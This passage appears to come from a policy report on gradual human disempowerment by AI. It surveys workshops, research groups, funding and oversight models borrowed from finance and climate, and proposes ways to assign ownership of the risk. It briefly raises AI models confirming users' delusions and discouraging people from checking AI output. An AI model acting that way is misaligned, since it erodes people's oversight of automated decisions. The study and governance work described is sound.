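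The organizers planned the third workshop for 23 and 24 May 2026 at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. The announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, said participants would again come from economics, political science and machine learning, and now also from sociology. The themes were political economy, the role of AI, and cultural and moral change. The San Diego workshop had considered what would happen to people. The Berkeley organizers also wanted to discuss how AI systems would think about themselves, and what it would be like for them to be independent economic actors. The question of AI systems as economic actors is relevant to the argument about property, which did not settle how they could come to own things.

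Several planned talks took up disputes from earlier in the debate, though the announcement gives only their titles. Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay described humans slowly losing control, chose the title "A typical, reasonably-good future". A talk on that subject would at least address the gap that Duvenaud identified. Seb Krier planned to discuss large-scale Coasian bargaining, the kind of deal that could get the ten firms out of their trap. David Krueger, another co-author of the 2025 paper, planned a talk on a more direct response, "The Mechanics of Pausing AGI". Anton Leicht's title, "The Permanent Periphery", suggests an interest in countries that do not lead in AI, which the argument about two rival states leaves out.

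### Other events about life after AGI

Crisostomi, Santilli and colleagues (2026) organized a workshop with a similar name at the ICLR machine-learning conference in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026. None of them had worked on the gradual disempowerment paper. The workshop's question was what research will still be relevant if AGI becomes widely available (P-AGI, *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop*, 2026). The organizers wanted to know how human insight could keep pace with automated research and how people could oversee it.

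The workshop's subject overlaps somewhat with gradual disempowerment. If an AI designs a drug and runs the trials, a biologist who no longer understands why the drug works has lost some influence over her field. But the workshop focused on how scientists should work in such a world, rather than on whether governments and markets would still serve people.

The Foresight Institute's *After AGI*, an event planned to coincide with ICML 2026 in Seoul, starts from a more hopeful premise: the heads of three AI companies predict a century of biological progress within a decade, shared prosperity and the end of all disease. Participants are to map good futures and consider how to share the benefits more widely. This may help supply the positive vision that Duvenaud says is lacking, provided that participants also work out why such a future would last. Counting "post-AGI" events would exaggerate how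 many people work on gradual disempowerment.

### Predicting 1940

Duvenaud told Wiblin that he is also working on a related forecasting project with several people, including Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models. They are trying to train a language model only on text written before a certain date, such as 1930. They could then use it to predict newspaper headlines from 1940 and measure the probability it assigned to the real ones.

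The first attempts would probably be poor. The researchers could improve the instructions and the additional training until the model did better on the decades they can check. They would then use the same methods with a model trained on text up to 2025 and ask it about 2035. Headlines have an advantage over statistics because nobody has to decide in advance what to count. For example, a forecaster who tracked only employment would miss people losing all their influence in a future where everyone still had a job.

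Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is difficult, since a novel from 1925 may come with an introduction from 1960 that mentions the Second World War. A more serious difficulty is that every government and company needed human workers between 1930 and 1940, as they did in every other decade the researchers could use for practice. Methods that predict those decades well could therefore fail when human workers are no longer needed, which is the situation Duvenaud most wants to predict. The model might still be useful for shorter forecasts, such as how voters will react to a new law on automation.

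The Schwartz Reisman Institute's subjects include law, health, education, privacy and AI safety, and gradual disempowerment is only one of its interests. In his interview, Duvenaud described himself as an amateur in most of the relevant fields and said he hoped his "insultingly naive" analysis would provoke historians, sociologists and economists into doing it better. He complained that most economists build models in which machines always complement human labor, and that they seem unable to imagine anything else.

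### Who works on which part

AHA Labs ("AI for Human Agency") has the clearest commitment to the problem among the organizations outside Prague that have taken up part of it. Its website gives gradual disempowerment as the reason for the project and says that science has no reliable way to measure or monitor it. But the project is very small. Its leader, Nowe Moore, who studied language, cognition and computer science, is the only team member listed on the website, though several researchers mentor her informally.

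AHA Labs' *Protect Decisions that are Yours to Make* (2026) divides gradual disempowerment into three losses. People may no longer be able to follow how others make the decisions that affect them, which Moore calls a loss of oversight. They may no longer be able to decide without AI, which is a loss of agency. Or they may decide freely but have no effect on what happens, which is a loss of impact.

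Moore's pilot study has four stages. In the first, a focus group of professionals would sort decisions by type, such as filtering, ranking and recommending. Moore assumes that ranking job applicants goes wrong in much the same way as ranking patients. If she is right, researchers could measure each type once and apply the result in many professions. They could test the assumption by first comparing errors in two fields before relying on it more widely.

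In the second stage, researchers would test AI models under conditions that impair human judgment, such as time pressure or ambiguous information. They would record how often the models made mistakes and how often the models encouraged people to stop checking. In the third, volunteers would share their conversations with AI and answer a short daily questionnaire about their decisions. Researchers would use this data to estimate how often people give up control in each situation.

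The last stage multiplies severity by probability to get an expected harm. Suppose a hospital's AI makes an error that would cause 100 units of harm, and staff accept it without checking in 1% of cases. A shop's AI makes an error that would cause 2 units of harm, and staff accept it half the time. Each has an expected harm of 1 unit. Moore wants the metric to account for both rare, severe failures and common, minor ones, which it does. But a manager would need to see severity and probability separately, because the hospital should prepare for a disaster and the shop should train its staff.

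The study can measure the first two losses better than the third. A voter can truthfully report in a daily questionnaire that she chose a party without consulting AI, but she can't report whether the government she elected will pay attention to her. Kulveit and colleagues were mainly concerned with this influence over government.

Moore planned preliminary studies for the middle of 2026 and prototype monitoring tools by the end of the year. She was looking for funders in the same months. She tells potential collaborators that even negative results would make "strong portfolio projects", so she apparently expects many of them to be early in their careers.

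Workshop Labs works on the economic part of the problem. In a summary of the emerging projects, Wiblin describes it as an attempt to extend the period in which AI complements people, by letting them create and own digital "clones" of their expertise. For example, a translator could train a model on twenty years of her corrections and rent it to publishers. She would keep earning from her skill, and a large AI company would not get it for free.

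The translator's position would depend on how scarce her skill was. If a thousand translators offered similar models, competition would push the rent down toward the cost of computing power. A general model might also become just as good without her corrections. Workshop Labs has the more modest goal of extending the period rather than making it permanent, and the extra time could be valuable if people used it to secure other kinds of influence.

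The Windfall Trust also works on economics. In Vancouver, Anna Yelizarova said its mission was to prepare society for the disruption that transformative AI would cause and to help all of humanity benefit from the wealth it creates. Schaeffer recorded that she sorts possible futures by whether AI assists or replaces workers and whether access to it is wide or restricted. This gives four scenarios, and Metaculus is helping to estimate which is most likely. People would have the least bargaining power if AI replaced them and only a few organizations could use it, and would probably keep much of their current bargaining power if AI assisted them and anyone could use it.

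The Meaning Alignment Institute focuses more on institutions and values. Ryan Lowe, who represented it in Vancouver, argued that researchers who align AI also have to consider the institutions in which companies develop and use it. He also criticized the usual practice of telling an AI what people value through written instructions and lists of preferences. If a woman plays a phone game every night instead of calling her sister, a list of her choices suggests that she values the game more, but she may care about her sister and simply be tired. The institute's "thick models of value" are meant to keep the information that such a list leaves out. This is relevant to the cultural part of the argument about gradual disempowerment, which depends on distinguishing people's own values from those that a machine has given them.

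Telic Research is involved through Raymond Douglas. His projects and his work on the workshops make him one of the people who have done most to turn gradual disempowerment into a field.

| Organization | Part of the problem | Place of gradual disempowerment in its work |
|---|---|---|
| AHA Labs | Measuring how people give up decisions to AI | Stated purpose |
| Telic Research | Theory, research ideas and workshops, through Douglas | A main subject of Douglas's work |
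| Schwartz Reisman Institute | Technology and society; support for the Vancouver workshop | One subject among many |
| Workshop Labs | Letting workers own AI models of their expertise | Addresses the economic part |
| Windfall Trust | Preparing for disruption and sharing the gains from AI | Addresses the economic part |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | Aligning AI together with institutions | Addresses values and institutions |

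The economic part of the argument attracts organizations partly because they can offer something definite, such as a product for translators or a plan for distributing income. It is less clear what an organization could sell or propose to stop a government from losing interest in its citizens. None of these six organizations works mainly on the state, where the loss of human influence could be hardest to reverse.

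### Money without a label

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the largest known donor to the ACS group in Prague, also supported several organizations whose members took part in the workshops. Nearly every grant in its 2025 list is for "general support", and no grant's stated purpose mentions gradual disempowerment. The list below covers six organizations outside Prague that had a speaker on the program of one of the first two workshops, with amounts from the fund.

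| Organization | Recommended in 2025 | Largest source within the fund |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | $756,000 | Average of all evaluators, $431,000 |
| Metaculus | $750,000 | Main Track, $665,000 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $311,000 | Fairness Track, $154,000 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $195,000 | Fairness Track, $195,000 |
| Foresight Institute | $175,000 | Freedom Track, $142,000 |
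| Meaning Alignment Institute | $149,000 | Fairness Track, $116,000 |

These amounts total $2,336,000, about 7% of the fund's recommendations for the year. GovAI will get $696,000 of its share only if it raises matching donations. The six groups spend far less than the total on gradual disempowerment. Metaculus runs forecasts on many subjects, and its chief executive, Deger Turan, is one of several people trying to build the proposed index. GovAI studies many aspects of AI policy, and Liam Patell's work on competing states is a small part of its research. If each group spent a tenth of its grant on gradual disempowerment, the sum would be about $234,000, a third of what the fund recommended for ACS.

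The six grants also came through different channels. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026), the fund created its Freedom and Fairness Tracks in 2024 for applications that target those two values. Almost all of the money for ACS came from evaluators on the Freedom Track, who contributed only $7,000 to GovAI and nothing to the AI & Democracy Foundation. An applicant who works on gradual disempowerment could present it as a threat to freedom, a question of fairness or an ordinary risk from AI. The choice may matter less than it appears to, since evaluators in 2025 often supported applications outside their own track.

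Telic Research, the Windfall Trust and Workshop Labs do not appear in the fund's published list for 2025. They may not have applied, and they may have had other income. The list also leaves out some grants.

Outside analysts also have no easy way to tell how much money goes to gradual disempowerment. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the 89 recommended organizations by what their websites said and put about 86% of the funds under AI. That category includes groups that test models for dangerous abilities, train journalists or lobby for regulation. To separate out gradual disempowerment, an analyst would have to ask each organization what its employees worked on during the year.

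The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round, according to *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. It also added three themed rounds of $2 million to $4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare, and "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment". The last theme pairs empowerment with making people themselves more capable, so it does not appear to be dedicated to gradual disempowerment. A project to improve human memory so that people can keep up with AI might qualify, but a historian who studies why Norway stayed democratic after it found oil would probably do better in the main round.

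Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, came closer to naming the risk in a call for work on AI governance. It gave the "permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI" as an example of what it wanted to prevent. That phrase doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every AI were aligned. Open Philanthropy said that other extreme risks could also count, and it invited short expressions of interest in six subject areas. A researcher studying gradual disempowerment could have applied, but would first have had to explain why a risk that doesn't require misaligned AI fit the call.

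Two other organizations have helped, though neither has provided dedicated funding. The Future of Life Institute publicized the idea by interviewing Duvenaud on its podcast, in an episode with a chapter on how to build the field of "post-AGI studies". Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, has raised money on Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a further $103,000 for it in 2025. Forethought is best known for its work on AI-enabled coups, so its supporters are funding research on a related danger that has identifiable culprits.

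Duvenaud told Wiblin that he considers ordinary research on loss of control massively underfunded, and research on how to align a whole civilization even more underfunded relative to its importance, though progress on the second is much harder. He also said the second is less neglected in one sense, because better forecasting, government and coordination would all help, and nobody opposes those. On this reasoning, a donor who already funds them can reasonably feel that the problem is covered, so it might not have a budget of its own. In his view, the neglected work is designing institutions with the help of language models, on the assumption that the alternative could be a total loss and not just a slightly worse government.

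One advantage of general support for such an unsettled subject is that a group can change direction when an idea fails without asking the donor's permission. But the group can also drop the subject altogether. Metaculus, for example, could spend its whole grant on forecasts of elections and epidemics and still use the money as the donor intended.

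## Whether a diffuse risk can have an organizational owner

To own a problem, an organization needs a mandate to deal with it, expertise in it, resources, some way to affect the outcome, and someone who holds it accountable for that outcome. A group that can drop gradual disempowerment whenever another subject looks more promising does not own the problem.

Suppose a country has a dam safety agency with a legal mandate to prevent failures. Its engineers know how dams crack, and water fees pay their salaries. The director can order an operator to lower a reservoir, and the minister can dismiss her if a dam bursts after she ignored a crack. She would miss the crack without engineers, and could only issue warnings about it if she had no power over the reservoir. If she answered to nobody, she could ignore the crack for years without consequences for herself.

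A university geologist who studies the same dam owns a research question, while the agency owns the risk. If she correctly predicts that the dam will burst, she has succeeded even though the agency has failed. Most groups that work on gradual disempowerment are in her position. They could finish every project on Douglas's list and people could still lose their influence, because nobody had the job of acting on the results. The research would still matter, since an agency has to know about a crack before it can repair it.

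There is a serious case that nobody could own gradual disempowerment the way an agency owns dams. Too many people cause it, the power to change its course belongs to companies and states, and nobody could tell whether an owner had succeeded. Appointing an owner might even do harm by giving everyone else a reason to stop worrying.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Gradual disempowerment would involve far more contributors than any government has, including every company that automates a department and every customer who chooses the cheaper service.

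Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that people are too quick to claim that individual responsibility is missing "in principle." In later work, they distinguish a responsibility void, where no individual is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The tax office looks more like the fragmented case. One manager decided to let small cases close without review, and another official let the software propose audits. Each can answer for her own decision, although neither chose the taxpayer's eventual position.

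Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, proposes assigning responsibility in advance. Independent investigators would separate individual mistakes from faults in an organization's design, and the government would then name particular people to oversee the design. If it failed again, everyone would know whose job it had been to watch it, however many people had contributed to the failure. Thompson admits that this would involve more people, but their duties would be precisely defined. Torpman calls this kind of duty prospective responsibility, in contrast to praise or blame for past actions.

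The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 led Thompson to add the condition that whoever oversees a risk should not also promote the activity that creates it. The American agency that regulated offshore drilling was also supposed to encourage it. Corruption at the agency contributed to the problem, but he thinks encouraging drilling would probably have overshadowed safety even without it. The government later split the agency into three parts. By the same reasoning, the official who promotes an "AI-first IRS" should not also judge whether employees can still overrule the software.

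This answers much of the objection inside a single organization, where someone has the authority to appoint an overseer. It helps less when the loss spreads across many organizations and countries. Thompson's three cases also began with disasters (the attacks of September 2001, the oil spill and the financial crisis), which gave investigators a date to work back from and a public that wanted answers. Gradual disempowerment might provide neither, so someone would have to appoint the overseers before anything had visibly gone wrong.

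### Who holds the levers

van de Poel and Sand note a common assumption in philosophy, that people cannot be responsible for things beyond their control. A research group in Prague cannot make an insurer keep its claims staff. Chin adds that gradual loss of control starts with AI that is good at many tasks, which is mostly what people want. It is therefore hard to manage at the source, and much of the work has to happen later, when organizations adopt AI and when people who lose their income need support. That leaves the levers with thousands of employers and agencies.

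But nobody expects an owner to have complete control. A city's fire service cannot stop people from smoking in bed, but it has fire engines, can inspect theaters, and in many places can close a theater whose exits are locked. The city holds the service responsible for how well it uses these powers and doesn't blame it for every fire.

To own the risk of gradual disempowerment, an organization would need at least one power of this kind, such as the right to inspect an agency's AI systems and suspend any that employees can no longer overrule. No research group has such a right, and only a government or a company could grant it. Researchers therefore cannot become owners by working harder, but the objection leaves open whether a public body could be one.

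### A quiet year

In a year without fires, a school's fire officer cannot prove that she saved anyone, but the principal can check that she held four drills and that everyone left the building within three minutes. These checks are a reasonable substitute for counting lives saved because investigators of real fires have learned that fast exits matter.

An owner of the risk of gradual disempowerment could be accountable for similar tasks. For example, an auditor could check how well an office caught planted errors and how well it worked on practice days without the software. None of this requires an agreed index of human influence.

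Nobody has studied an actual case of gradual disempowerment. A tax office might pass all these tests while the government above it stopped listening to voters, and no past case shows how often that would happen. Until researchers know which duties protect people's influence, an owner might become very good at drills that don't help. It could be held accountable for carrying out its duties fairly soon, but accountability for the outcome would have to wait for that research.

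### When an owner lets others off

Thompson describes a familiar ritual in which a leader publicly takes full responsibility, suffers few consequences, and so ends the search for others at fault. A well-known institute working on gradual disempowerment could similarly discourage people from asking who else is responsible. Duvenaud worried that even a workshop might make people think experts were handling the problem.

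Whether an owner did more good than harm would depend on how much other groups cut back their own work in response. Suppose ten ministries each have five people who study how automation affects citizens' influence, and the government creates a central office with a staff of 20. If each ministry then takes one person off this work, the total rises from 50 to 60. If each takes three off, the total falls to 40, and the central staff probably know less about what goes on inside each ministry than the people they replaced.

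Hardly any ministry or company has people assigned to gradual disempowerment, so a central office would have very little existing work to crowd out at present. The greater danger seems to be that nobody takes on the problem. *Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of who puts clinical research into practice in Sweden, points out that a collective responsibility can become nobody's. If crowding out did become a problem, the central office could be set up to require answers from the ministries instead of doing their analysis for them.

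### Three watchdogs over finance

*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* gives financial crises and global warming as examples of the problem of many hands. Governments have created bodies to deal with both, so researchers can see how such bodies work in practice.

Before 2008, American financial regulators mostly watched their own types of firm, much as the tax agency's impact assessments cover one use of AI at a time. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in 2010 to watch the financial system as a whole. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the heads of the main federal financial regulators are members. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), the council can recommend that a member agency act, or ask Congress for a law if no agency has the authority, but it is not a regulator. Its strongest power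 is designation, which places a nonbank company, such as a large insurer, under Federal Reserve supervision and requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Secretary. Each year, every voting member must state that government and industry are taking all reasonable steps against systemic risk, or explain what else they should do.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) began work in 2011. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it ranks risks, issues warnings and recommends remedies, and can send the Council of the European Union a confidential warning if it thinks an emergency is likely. It has no binding powers over its members. Its recommendations follow the principle of "act or explain", so an authority that does not act on one has to give its reasons, according to Banco de España's *European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)*.

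The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), a statutory body since 2013, has more power. It sets an extra layer of capital that British banks must hold against a downturn, and it can give the two main financial regulators binding directions on some matters, such as limits on mortgage lending. On other matters it makes recommendations, and the regulators must follow them or explain why they haven't. A committee of Parliament questions the FPC's members.

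All three bodies have numbers to work with. The US Office of Financial Research, which collects data for FSOC, had 162 employees and a budget of $119 million in fiscal 2024. One widely used indicator in Europe is the gap between credit and GDP:

gap = credit to households and companies, as a percentage of GDP − the long-run trend of that percentage.

Bank supervisors who meet in Basel proposed a rule in 2010 that turns the gap into an amount of extra capital. A bank holds none while the gap is below 2 percentage points and 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets once the gap reaches 10. In between, the percentage is

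2.5 × (gap − 2)/8.

If credit is 156% of GDP and its trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points and the extra capital is 1.25%. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would have to hold another £1.25 billion.

The supervisors chose this indicator because the gap had often widened before banking crises. But a long boom also raises the trend, so the gap can stay negative for years after the boom ends, and the rule then requires no extra capital, whatever else is happening. This happened in Britain after 2008, and the FPC relied on its own judgment instead. The supervisors could at least compare the rule with dozens of crises, while a committee on gradual disempowerment would have none to help it choose a threshold.

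Even in finance, good monitoring took time to set up. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2012), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called the task of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) inherently challenging, partly because successive crises do not develop in the same way. It recommended that FSOC systematically collect and share key indicators of risk. *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (GAO, 2014) found that FSOC had taken some steps on GAO's recommendations but still had more to do.

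### Where the watchdogs fell short

FSOC used its strongest power on only three insurers and the lender GE Capital. The Federal Reserve never finished the stricter rules meant for them. A court overturned one designation, and FSOC had withdrawn the other three by October 2018. One of the insurers, Prudential, had more assets when FSOC released it than when FSOC designated it. The Congressional Research Service thinks the power may have proved politically untenable.

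The Financial Stability Oversight Council's (FSOC's) recommendations were often too vague for anyone to be at fault for ignoring them. GAO's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023) examined 164 recommendations from 2015 to 2022 in six areas of risk. Of these, 55% did not name anyone to carry them out, and only 7% gave a date. FSOC's staff replied that the member agencies knew which recommendations applied to them because they had helped write them.

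FSOC can also identify a danger and still fail to stop it. In 2021 it made a nonbinding recommendation that regulators make sure financial institutions were attentive to the risk of higher interest rates. Its members and committees discussed interest rates at 12 meetings between June 2022 and January 2023. Three American banks failed that spring as rates rose. GAO's early findings on two of them were risky business strategies and weak risk management.

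The European bodies have had similar trouble. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warned eight countries in 2016 about risks from house prices and household debt. The risks remained, and in 2019 it sent formal recommendations to six of them. In 2018 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) examined British pension funds' borrowing against government bonds, but it could not give orders to the pensions regulator. When bond prices fell in September 2022, funds that had borrowed this way had to sell bonds, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England had to buy about £19 billion of bonds to stop the spiral.

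FSOC's level of activity has also depended on who was in office. Staff and budgets grew under some Treasury Secretaries and shrank under others, and climate change went on and off its agenda. FSOC's 2019 guidance made designation harder, and its 2023 guidance made it easier again. The ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026) reported a proposal to bring back several of the 2019 hurdles. FSOC was still working on the final version in July 2026.

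FSOC has also begun to look at AI. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the July meeting mentions a working group on AI and a discussion of how AI might affect labor and capital markets. In September, FSOC staff reported that household finances were broadly healthy, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). FSOC is right to check this, but people who are losing influence may have healthy finances for a long time, so a body that monitors incomes and loans could miss relative disempowerment completely.

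The comparison with finance is weakest on measurement. A financial crisis produces losses in dollars, failed banks and a fairly clear end date. Its victims also keep the power to demand reform, as voters did after 2008. If gradual disempowerment went far enough, its victims would no longer be able to punish a negligent watchdog. Governments also usually want banks to be stable, but they might gain from needing their citizens less.

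### Assessing without acting

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has even less power than FSOC. Two United Nations agencies founded it in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. It does no research and cannot require any country to reduce emissions. Every several years, hundreds of scientists, most of whom the panel does not pay, read the published research and write an assessment. Other experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then work with the scientists to approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

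The IPCC uses a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. It rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies as low, medium or high, then combines the two into a level of confidence. When it can estimate a probability, it uses "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. This lets readers follow a claim through successive reports. In 1995 the IPCC said the balance of evidence favored a human influence on the climate. By 2007 it considered it very likely that people had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming unequivocal.

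The procedure has not prevented every mistake. The 2007 assessment wrongly suggested that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, reviewed the process and found it successful overall, but asked for stronger management and better handling of reviewers' comments. It also criticized some authors for expressing high confidence in claims that had little evidence. Researchers working on gradual disempowerment would be constantly tempted to do the same, because their field has so little data.

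The IPCC has done well as the owner of a question. Governments now argue much less about whether people are warming the planet. But yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990, because the decisions that would reduce them belong to governments, companies and households. The IPCC does not own the risk, in the sense that nobody could fairly dismiss its authors for the rise in emissions.

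*Managing pandemics as super wicked problems* observes that the people trying to solve climate change also contribute to it. Gradual disempowerment resembles climate change in this way too, while financial crises do not. A legislator who worries about gradual disempowerment may well ask an AI to summarize the bills she votes on. The staff of an office that monitors the risk might do the same, especially if the office has a tight budget.

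*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* contrasts overfishing in a bay, which a fisherman can see for himself, with overuse of the atmosphere, which only extensive research can reveal. That research does, however, produce a physical measurement. An observatory in Hawaii has recorded the concentration of carbon dioxide since 1958, and the concentration has risen from about 315 parts per million to more than 420. Researchers who disagree about much else can agree on that number, but to measure citizens' influence over their government, they would first have to agree on what influence is.

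A panel modeled on the IPCC would also have little to assess. The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science cited more than 14,000 publications, while Collins's reading list on gradual disempowerment had 19 entries. Such a panel would make more sense once other researchers had produced ten or twenty years of measurements. Line-by-line approval would still be awkward then, because governments would be approving sentences about whether they still depend on their own people.

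### Four possible designs

A single dedicated institute would be the easiest option to set up, since one large donor could fund it. Economists, historians and machine-learning researchers could work in the same building for longer than a two-year contract. This would answer the complaint from San Diego that it is nobody's job to think about these questions. The institute would have expertise and resources, but its mandate would come only from its donors, and it could not make others act. It would also be the option most likely to let others stop caring about the problem.

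The field is now roughly a loose network. This costs little to run and suits a subject in which nobody knows which approach will work. If one group concentrates on wages and another on chatbots, a mistake by either does not mislead the whole field. But nobody has to finish anything. The Gradual Disempowerment Index, for example, has not appeared, and there is nobody in particular to ask why. Equilibria Network, a nonprofit that applies methods from complex systems science, says it looks for "partial solutions" to problems like gradual disempowerment. That is a sensible aim for one member of a network, but partial solutions do not combine into a full one on their own.

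A public monitor would be an official body that collects figures and publishes warnings. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American agency that develops measurement standards, could treat the human share of decisive coalitions as one dimension of AI risk. Denmark's Systemic Risk Council issues observations as well as warnings and recommendations. The council uses observations to note that a risk may be building up. They are always made public and do not oblige anyone to act. A monitor of gradual disempowerment could similarly start with observations while its evidence was weak, and reserve recommendations for cases where an agency had clearly lost the ability to correct its software.

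The monitor's independence would be harder to arrange. The Office of Financial Research gets its money from a levy on large banks, so it does not need a yearly vote in Congress. But its director sets the budget in consultation with the Treasury Secretary, so the budget still doubled between 2019 and 2024 and was then due to shrink. A levy on AI companies would therefore protect a monitor from legislators but not from ministers. The monitor would also be part of the state, which is one of the systems it would have to judge.

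The remaining option is to assign duties within AI companies and the agencies and firms that use AI, because they control how it is built and used. An agency could appoint an official who must keep enough trained employees to run the office without the software, and who can stop a system that makes this impossible. An AI company could be required to test whether its model discourages people from checking the output. Chin lists the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Gradual loss of control has no separate entry, so adding one would be an obvious step.

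Organizations with such duties would have a strong interest in passing their own tests. Thompson describes the same conflict in the credit-rating agencies, which banks paid to rate the securities they wanted to sell. Moody's earned nearly half its revenue from rating such securities in the year before the collapse. The US Senate approved a plan under which an independent board would choose the agency for each new security and the bank would pay regardless of the rating, but the final law left it out. The same plan would suit the "agency audits" that RAND is developing, with a board choosing the auditor and the AI company paying.

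Duties inside organizations and a public monitor seem to work best together. Officials in each agency would have the power to act but would see only their own office. The monitor could track the whole pattern, though it would have little power to change it. An institute or a network could develop the tests that both would use.

This combination would still not address competition between states. If one country dropped its duties to gain an advantage, no domestic monitor could stop it. An international agreement might. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is an encouraging example, although governments had to control only a limited group of chemicals and could count the tonnes that factories produced.

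### Scoring the existing groups

The scores below are judgments based on what each group has published. A 2 means the group has enough of the quality being scored to own the whole risk, a 1 means it has some, and a 0 means it has none or almost none. A question mark means too little is public to judge.

| Group | Mandate | Expertise | Resources | Means | Accountability | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
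| ACS | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Chose the problem itself; strong on theory; money for a few researchers |
| Telic Research | 1 | 1 | ? | 0 | 0 | Contributes mainly through one person, Douglas |
| AHA Labs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Clearest stated purpose; one listed team member, looking for funding |
| Equilibria Network | 1 | 1 | ? | 0 | 0 | Names the problem as an example of what it works on |
| Schwartz Reisman Institute | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Supports events and a chair; one subject among many |
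| RAND | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Broad policy staff and a formal model; can only advise |
| Anthropic | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Can change Claude and study its users; controls only its own product |

No group scores 2 for mandate, because no public authority has assigned the problem to any of them. The groups that score 1 chose it themselves and could choose something else next year, so a stricter reader might give them all 0. RAND's 2 for expertise is also generous, since its staff know a lot about government and the economy but its work on this risk is new.

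Anthropic is the only one of these groups that can directly affect the outcome. If *Who's in Charge?* shows that Claude confirms people's delusions, the company can train the next version to do it less. It cannot make customers keep their employees, and it has a commercial reason not to try. Like the credit rating agencies, it also has a conflict of interest when it measures its own product.

The zeros for accountability may be the easiest to misread, because all seven groups answer to somebody, such as a university, donors, clients or shareholders. But they answer for papers, events or profits. If people had measurably less influence in 2030 than they have now, no director would have to resign or even explain what went wrong.

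A donor could change this slightly without waiting for a government. FSOC's members must state each year whether everyone is taking all reasonable steps, and a grant could require a similar statement. ACS, for example, would have to publish each year whether the loss of influence had become more likely, which organizations should have acted, and whether they did. ACS would still have no power over those organizations, but it would have to name them, which FSOC mostly failed to do.

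The tax agency could go further by appointing one official to preserve its employees' ability to overrule the software. It could give her a staff and the authority to suspend a system, and have the Treasury's inspectors examine her results every year. She would then have all five parts of ownership, but only for that agency's share of the risk. The companies that sell the software and the other agencies that buy it would each need someone in the same role.
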